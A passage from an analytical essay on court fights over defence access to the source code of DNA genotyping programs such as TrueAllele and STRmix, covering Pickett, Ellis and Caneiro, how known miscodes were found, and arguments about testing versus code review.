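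The holding also covers only novel genotyping software at a Frye hearing. A defendant who faces a program that New Jersey courts have already accepted might not benefit from it. In 2023, the state's Supreme Court replaced Frye in criminal cases with a test modelled on Daubert. The reasoning should still apply, since a judge who assesses reliability directly has at least as much reason to care whether the code works.

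The panel did not rule on the Confrontation Clause. One of the defence groups had argued that the code was itself a testimonial statement, but the panel put off "questions of defendant's confrontation rights at trial" in footnote 8 of its opinion. *Pickett* therefore supports the 2018 article's due process argument and neither supports nor weakens its Confrontation Clause argument.

### How the known errors came to light

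The panel relied heavily on the history of STRmix but misstated it. It wrote that in 2015, after STRmix "was forced to reveal its source code", analysts found errors that led to misleading results, and that independent reviewers of the code uncovered false results in sixty cases. Elsewhere in the opinion, it conceded that testing had revealed these errors first.

Less than two weeks later, STRmix's makers published a correction (STRmix 2021). They quoted Heimdahl and Matthews's brief as stating that flaws in genotyping programs "including STRmix" and in breathalyzers "frequently went undiscovered" until a court case led to a review of the code. They replied that neither code review nor a court case had revealed any of STRmix's miscodes.

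The brief was misleading about how the STRmix errors were discovered, but the court went further than the brief did. Even the Monmouth County Prosecutor's Office, which accuses Heimdahl of either untruthfulness or negligence in *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro* (2025), accepts that the judges themselves added the sentence saying nobody discovered the errors until the code was examined.

The court also quoted a Washington State ruling that Adams had found issues in STRmix's code that "negatively affected the functioning of the software". According to the correction, the transcript shows Adams agreeing only that he had learned important things about how STRmix works that he could not have learned elsewhere.

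In *Probabilistic genotyping code review and testing* (2022), Buckleton, Bright and colleagues, who develop STRmix, described eighteen miscodes found in programs already in use.

| Program | Miscodes | How people found them |
|---|---|---|
| STRmix | 14 | Three from odd results in use (two by users, one by the developers); eleven by recalculating intermediate results (three by a user validating the program, eight by the developers) |
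| Lab Retriever | 2 | Testers tried to reproduce the result for a clean sample from one person |
| EuroForMix | 1 | A result differed greatly from STRmix's on the same mixture |
| FST | 1 | Defence analysts reran a validation sample and got a different ratio from the one on record |

In each case somebody found the fault by noticing a strange result and tracing it to a small part of the code, rather than by reading through the code first.

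The sixty cases were in Queensland. In December 2014 the state's laboratory noticed that STRmix gave slightly different ratios for the same person in an ordinary run and in a database search. The fault appeared only in rare conditions. It was more common when the analyst assumed too many contributors, which the developers had wrongly recommended as the safer choice. They released a corrected version within two weeks. The reported ratio changed in 23 of the sixty cases, and the developers say the laboratory amended its reports before any of the cases came to court.

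Buckleton and colleagues call these changes minor, but they did not have the Queensland figures and based their judgment on ten mixtures of their own. In some of the other 37 cases, the fault may have changed the calculated ratio without changing the reported one, because Australian laboratories report no ratio above 100 billion.

### What this does to the argument for access

The record suggests that an expert who reads the code is unlikely to find errors that testing missed. Independent experts had inspected STRmix's code three times by February 2021. They found no miscodes that affected its results, although some were present at the time. Lab Retriever's code was public, but nobody had reported its two errors.

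Some of the imbalance arises because dozens of laboratories run STRmix every day, while outsiders had read its code three times, under restrictions. STRmix's developers also had some connection with all eighteen miscodes, and they acknowledge that the sample is not random.

The same record is not very reassuring about testing. EuroForMix had been validated and was in use when the developers of EuroForMix and STRmix compared the two programs and found an error in it. For one person who had contributed to a four-person mixture, STRmix gave a ratio of about 60 quintillion in favour, and EuroForMix gave about 56 to 1 against. After the correction, 718 of 3,198 comparisons with non-contributors changed by a factor of more than a thousand. Buckleton and colleagues think validation could have caught the error, and assume that the developers either did not run the relevant tests or did not look closely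 enough at the results. Matthews and her co-authors had recommended comparing programs in 2020.

The episode also weakens one of the court's reasons for ordering disclosure. The panel thought code review was especially important for genotyping software because a likelihood ratio has no true value to check against. But at one locus in the EuroForMix mixture, the contributor's genotype was clear from the chart, and Buckleton and colleagues could calculate what the ratio should have been. Tests like this can expose some arithmetic errors, at least in simple cases.

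FST is the clearest example in favour of access, though not quite in the way the court supposed. The defence analysts noticed the problem by running the program, then used the code to find its cause. Without the code, the Legal Aid Society's lawyers had not been able to explain why their rebuilt version gave different results from FST. Buckleton and colleagues agree that a reviewer could also have found the function just by reading the code.

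Perlin compared software to a car in Forensic Magazine's *Corey Pickett Case Puts New Jersey Courts and TrueAllele Head-to-Head*, arguing that people learn how a car works from a test run and not from its blueprints: "Lawyers read, scientists test." Volkswagen's diesel cars complicate his comparison. They passed official emissions tests because their software detected the test conditions and turned on the pollution controls. Outside researchers were able to expose the discrepancy because they chose their own test conditions, and others later found the responsible code.

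The evidence therefore favours giving the defence both the code and a working program, and letting an expert use them together. Adams had asked for this, but Cybergenetics's terms ruled it out. If reading alone seldom finds errors, letting an expert read the code under supervision, without running it, is of little use. The company separately let defence experts test the finished program online, but they could not use the code to trace an odd result to its source.

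Buckleton and colleagues, who make STRmix, write that the right to code review "unambiguously should" be respected, and that the useful debate is about its conditions. They prefer supervised inspection under a non-disclosure agreement, and they lend defence experts a working copy of STRmix for renewable 60-day periods.

### After the ruling

On 16 February 2021, the day STRmix's makers issued their correction, Hudson County's prosecutors asked the Appellate Division to reconsider its ruling. According to Cybergenetics' *Hudson County files motion for reconsideration* (2021), the prosecutors argued that the opinion "relied on incorrect information". The panel refused on 2 March. Two days later, the state's Supreme Court put the ruling on hold so that the prosecutors could apply for leave to appeal.

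In her brief supporting that application, Schwartz repeated the correction and warned that lawyers were already using the ruling in other kinds of cases. Within a month, defence lawyers in a child pornography case had cited it to request source code unrelated to DNA. She asked the court to limit the ruling to TrueAllele. She also pointed out that excluding TrueAllele's results because the code was not disclosed would deprive Ferrara of evidence in his favour.

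No published account seems to record how the Supreme Court decided the application, whether Adams or anyone else reviewed the code under the order, or how the prosecution of Pickett ended. Buckleton and colleagues described the case as "still being litigated" in 2022. The ruling probably still stands, since in January 2025 the Monmouth County Prosecutor's Office was still criticizing the errors in it without suggesting that a higher court had overturned it.

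## United States v. Ellis and the dispute over adequate testing

A month after filing their brief in *Pickett*, Heimdahl and Matthews made the same case at greater length in a federal court in western Pennsylvania. Prosecutors there were relying on TrueAllele results against Lafon Ellis and cited more than 35 validation studies as proof that the program was reliable. Ellis's lawyer, Khasha Attaran, hired the two computer scientists to explain why the defence still needed the source code. In their *Declaration of Dr. Mats Heimdahl and Dr. Jeanna Matthews* (2020), they answered that the studies test TrueAllele's method and reveal very little about its code.

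### How software can pass its tests and still be wrong

Their main illustration is a program that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n. Validating it would mean running a few values of n, checking the sums and asking the client whether this was the program they wanted. Verifying it would mean looking for conditions that might break the code, such as negative numbers, very large ones or long user names. If the programmer stored the total in a format that cannot hold a number above 4,294,967,295, the program would be right for every n up to 92,681 and wrong for any larger n. In many programming languages the total would start again from zero once it passed the limit, so when n is 92,689 the program would print 704,409 instead of 4,295,671,705.

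Anyone can check a sum, but an analyst cannot work out by hand what likelihood ratio TrueAllele should have reported, so a wrong one may look as plausible as a right one. The example also shows why testers benefit from having the code. A tester who has read it knows about the limit and will try a number on each side of it, while a tester without it has to find the right number by luck.

Heimdahl and Matthews conclude that test results "cannot be interpolated" and that validation studies are "utterly inadequate" to show that the software is correct. This is too strong if they mean that the studies provide no evidence about the software. If 3,000 independent tests on samples like those in casework all succeed, one can be about 95% confident that the program fails on fewer than one such sample in a thousand. But the program could still have failed on Ellis's sample, and his lawyers needed to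 know whether it had. The calculation also assumes that the testers would recognise a failure. They would notice if the program excluded a known contributor, but probably not if it reported a ratio of a billion when the correct ratio was a million.

The declaration also compares software to a laboratory. Even if every scientist in a field accepted a new DNA technique, a defendant could still ask whether the laboratory was contaminated, whether its machines were calibrated and whether the staff followed the procedure. TrueAllele does the laboratory's work, and Cybergenetics was asking the defence to rely on the technique's reputation instead of inspecting the software.

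Little of the checking had been independent either. Perlin was an author of all but two of the documents classed as peer-reviewed articles. One of those two thanked him and two colleagues for their guidance, and the other stated that it did not address TrueAllele's use on forensic samples.

Heimdahl and Matthews also call the variation between repeated runs of the program unexplained and troubling. In an earlier case, Cybergenetics had analysed one sample four times and obtained ratios of 389 million, 1.9 billion, 6.03 billion and 17.8 billion. Perlin reported 6.03 billion as the centre of the range. Some variation is normal in a program that searches at random, and all four ratios support the same conclusion, but a jury would want to know that the highest was about 46 times the lowest.

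### The defect estimate

Heimdahl and Matthews also say it is "virtually certain" that TrueAllele contains flaws. They cite a 1999 encyclopedia article on software reliability, which reports that professional programmers average six defects per 1,000 lines of code. For TrueAllele's 170,000 lines, that comes to 1,020 defects.

This is an estimate of the mistakes programmers make while writing code, before anyone has tested it. The declaration obscures this by stating that "there will be" six flaws per 1,000 lines. If the developers found and fixed 95% of them, 51 would remain, and if they found and fixed 99.5%, about five would. Nobody outside the company knows the true proportion. Many of the remaining flaws would also be harmless to a defendant, such as a misspelt menu item. It is reasonable to expect some faults to remain in a program of this size, and laboratories were already using STRmix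 when its miscodes were discovered. But the figure of 1,020 doesn't show how many remain, let alone how many could change a likelihood ratio.

### Rules for aircraft and medical devices

Makers of aircraft software have to produce the kind of evidence that Heimdahl and Matthews found missing. Under the aviation standard DO-178C, they must show that their tests cover every requirement and run every line of the source code, and that they have looked for numerical and memory errors. US law requires makers of complex medical devices to keep a documented quality system.

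IEEE 1012, a more general standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, sets out how to verify and validate a system. It has four "integrity levels", based on how much harm a failure could do. For the most critical systems, it calls for independent verification and validation by an organisation separate from the developer in its technical work, management and finances.

Heimdahl and Matthews argued that TrueAllele should be classed as a safety-critical system because an error could send an innocent person to prison or to execution. No regulator had classed it that way. Governments enforce safety standards on aviation manufacturers, but nobody had imposed anything similar on genotyping software, so Heimdahl and Matthews were arguing about what a court ought to demand. They did not claim to know that Cybergenetics had worked carelessly. They wanted its requirements, test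 plans and bug reports to find out whether it had.

### Two computers

According to Matthews's notes for a defence lawyers' seminar, *Litigating DNA Software Panel* (2022), *Ellis* was the first federal case in which a court ordered disclosure of TrueAllele's source code. The order also covered outside code libraries and other "dependencies" that the program needs to run, the engineering documents, records of errors during the developers' validation study, and records of false inclusions and exclusions.

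Matthews writes that the defence experts then got access to two computers. One held a working executable, which they could test but not look inside. The other held source code that they could not build into a working program. Many dependencies and some source files were missing, and someone had taken the remaining files out of their folders and put them all together. There were no build instructions, and the computer ran an operating system on which Cybergenetics did not normally build TrueAllele. Matthews compares the first computer to a running car with its bonnet locked, and the second to a pile of parts from a dismantled car.

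The experts had wanted to follow the program step by step as it processed Ellis's data. According to Matthews, one of the prosecution's experts agreed that nobody could tell from the material provided which functions the program would have used on that data.

Prosecutors replied that the defence could test functions one at a time, and that letting it build a complete version of the program would expose Cybergenetics to too much risk. Matthews says they never explained what the extra risk was. It seems small, since the experts could already read the source code on one computer and run the finished program on the other.

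The prosecution also suggested running the executable on public data, such as DNA profiles from Rutgers University. Matthews objects that no one has defined the correct ratio for such samples, so the program can hardly fail the test, and that preparing and automating hundreds of tests would take a lot of work. Success on the Rutgers samples would not rule out an error in Ellis's case. The experts also could not confirm that the executable came from the code they had been shown, because a programmer can change code without changing the version number. They could largely solve this problem if they were able to build the program themselves and compare the two executables.

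From this experience Matthews drew up advice for lawyers negotiating a protective order:

| What to ask for | Why |
|---|---|
| Searchable files and the tools the developers use | A reader has to jump from the place where a program calls a function to the function itself |
| A debugger, which runs a program one step at a time | It shows which code the program executes on the client's own data |
| All dependencies, including external databases | The error may be in the data that the program consults |
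| A way for experts to work together from different places | The review may need computer scientists, statisticians and geneticists |
| Permission to bring in data and testing tools | The prosecution's own proposal to use the Rutgers data would have required it |
| Limited digital notes, with short extracts of code | The experts have to explain their findings to the court |

She also recommends that the order list the required materials in more detail than the *Ellis* order did. The notes give only the defence's side of the dispute. They contain no report of an error in TrueAllele or of a ruling on whether a jury could hear its results.

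### Code review in State v. Caneiro

A New Jersey murder case soon raised the question of what happens when defence experts do see the code and find nothing wrong. In November 2018 firefighters found Keith Caneiro, his wife and their two children dead at their burning house in Colts Neck. Prosecutors charged his brother Paul. Bode Technology, a private laboratory, analysed DNA with STRmix version 2.5.11, and the State Police laboratory used version 2.8.0. The defence asked Judge Marc Lemieux to exclude the results, and he held a hearing in late 2024 under the state's new Daubert-style test.

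Heimdahl and Nathan Adams were witnesses, but Matthews was not. Adams had spent three days with the code of version 2.5.11 in November 2022 and could not build it. Paul Martin, a computer scientist who teaches at Johns Hopkins University, read parts of both versions without running them. Neither Adams nor Martin found a bug, and Martin called the code "quite good".

Martin noticed that the newer version had a component called SafeMath, which checks that numbers fit into the space the program has set aside for them. Version 2.5.11 lacked this check, which guards against the fault in Heimdahl and Matthews's adding program. Martin thought independent verification would have caught the omission, but nobody showed that it had affected any result. To find out whether it mattered in Caneiro's case, an expert would have had to watch the program process his samples, which neither reviewer did.

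Tamar Lerer, a deputy public defender, argued that the review was "necessary but not sufficient". In *Proposed Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law*, Lerer (2025) wrote that verification and validation can take up half the cost of developing software, and that no public defender could pay for that in a single case. She cited the IEEE's 2021 comment to a federal agency that courts and laboratories should consider DNA software reliable only after independent verification and validation. All three software engineers at the hearing said STRmix had not undergone this process. ESR, the New Zealand government institute that helped create the program, also tests it, and Lerer pointed to an official review that urged ESR to earn more from its products.

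Her argument is consistent with what Heimdahl and Matthews wrote in *Ellis*, where they wanted access so that an expert could look for errors. But in *Caneiro* the defence had at least some access, and argued instead that the prosecution had to prove the software sound whether or not anyone found an error.

### The prosecution's answer

The Monmouth County Prosecutor's Office (2025) replied that STRmix works. It said that 89 US laboratory systems had validated the program on samples from known people, and that its developers had run more than nine billion comparisons with people who had not contributed to the sample. In one published study, 31 laboratories pooled 2,825 mixtures and made over 28 million such comparisons. The prosecutors answered the complaint that developers had written most of the studies by asking, "If not them, then who?" John Buckleton, one of STRmix's creators, testified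 that he had no evidence the program had ever produced a large false inclusion.

This is strong evidence that STRmix rarely produces strong evidence against the wrong person, but it is weaker evidence about the code than the number of comparisons suggests. The 31-laboratory study included about 10,000 comparisons for every mixture. STRmix first works out which genotypes could explain a mixture and then compares people with the result, so the most complicated part of the program was tested on something closer to 2,825 different problems than 28 million. Comparisons with non-contributors also do little to show whether the likelihood ratio for a real contributor is the right size.

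The prosecutors also used the defence's own courtroom demonstration. One of Caneiro's lawyers ran STRmix on a laptop with the same data and settings as an earlier test and got identical results. That shows the program is repeatable, but a bug can produce the same wrong answer every time.

### The ruling

Lemieux admitted the evidence in March 2025. His *Findings and Conclusions of the Court* (Lemieux 2025) followed *Pickett* in treating computer science as a relevant field alongside forensic genetics. But he took his software standards largely from a 2016 paper by forensic geneticists, two of whom, Buckleton and Michael Coble, were prosecution witnesses. The paper's recommendations include documenting every version and disclosing bugs. It does not consider reading source code a useful way to establish facts in court, but would allow it if a court asked.

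He found that IEEE 1012 was voluntary and that no authority had ever regulated STRmix as safety-critical. He reasoned that brake failure in a car causes harm at once, whereas a DNA result reaches a jury only through an expert whom the defence can cross-examine. The legal point is sound, since a court cannot easily hold a program to a standard that nobody has made binding. The comparison with brakes is less convincing, because a jury can correct a mistake only if somebody can point it out, and Heimdahl and Matthews were worried about errors that look like ordinary results.

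Lemieux's account of verification is the weakest part of the opinion. He wrote that it "has nothing to do with the reliable functionality of a program" and described it as checking that the product is the one the customer asked for, which Heimdahl and Matthews call validation. Yet he quoted a textbook that defines verification as checking software against its stated requirements, and a genotyping program that miscalculates its own formula fails that check.

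He gave a better answer elsewhere in the opinion, which is that STRmix writes out the steps of its calculations. A criminologist at California's justice department used those steps to find three of the program's miscodes. Recalculating them is verification in Heimdahl and Matthews's sense, and a user can do it without the source code. This also weakens the defence's claim that nobody can check the program's output, at least for the steps a person can recalculate. Buckleton put the share of the code that had been tested at 85%, which Martin doubted. DO-178C would require testing all of it.

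Lemieux gave "minimal weight" to the software expert Heimdahl, who had read STRmix's documents, judged them inadequate and gone no further. Cross-examination also showed that Heimdahl had taken claims about STRmix and breathalyzers from newspaper reports without checking them. He and Matthews had used the same examples in *Ellis*. Lemieux also gave minimal weight to Adams, another software expert, mainly because Adams had not told ESR or the court that he could not build the program, either during his visit or in the eight months before his report. Martin had asked ESR for help and received it. Lemieux gave Martin's opinions "significant weight", though he thought them mostly superficial, and counted Martin's praise of the code in STRmix's favour.

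These reasons were specific to each witness, and Adams's conduct in particular made it hard to blame ESR for the failed review. Still, the prosecution called no software engineer of its own, and the three who testified agreed that STRmix lacked independent verification. Lemieux did not find them wrong, but he held that the law did not require independent verification.

He also treated adversarial code review as a kind of peer review. He acknowledged that passing such a review does not prove a program reliable, but he dismissed the experts' belief in undiscovered bugs as speculation. A restricted review is therefore risky for the defence, because experts who cannot build or run the program are unlikely to find much, and the prosecution can then use their failure to support its case. Adams had already refused to review version 2.8.0 because he felt "complicit" in reviews too limited to be meaningful.

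The federal courts had moved in the same direction. In *Ellis*, Heimdahl and Matthews had cited *United States v. Gissantaner*, in which a Michigan judge excluded STRmix in 2019, as a sign that courts were becoming more demanding. An appeals court reversed that decision in 2021. Lemieux relied on the appeals court's view that the question is whether a method can be tested, "not whether it always gets it right".

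Lemieux's opinion is an unpublished trial-court ruling, so other New Jersey judges need not follow it. CFJC Today's *New Jersey man found guilty of killing brother and his family* (2026) reports that a jury convicted Caneiro of the four murders on 13 February 2026. In April Lemieux denied the defence's motion for a new trial, which accused him of hostility towards its lead lawyer. According to Generation Why's *Paul Caneiro Sentenced for 2018 Murders of His Brother and Family*, a page on a podcast's website, Caneiro received four consecutive life sentences without parole on 19 May and still denies the crimes.
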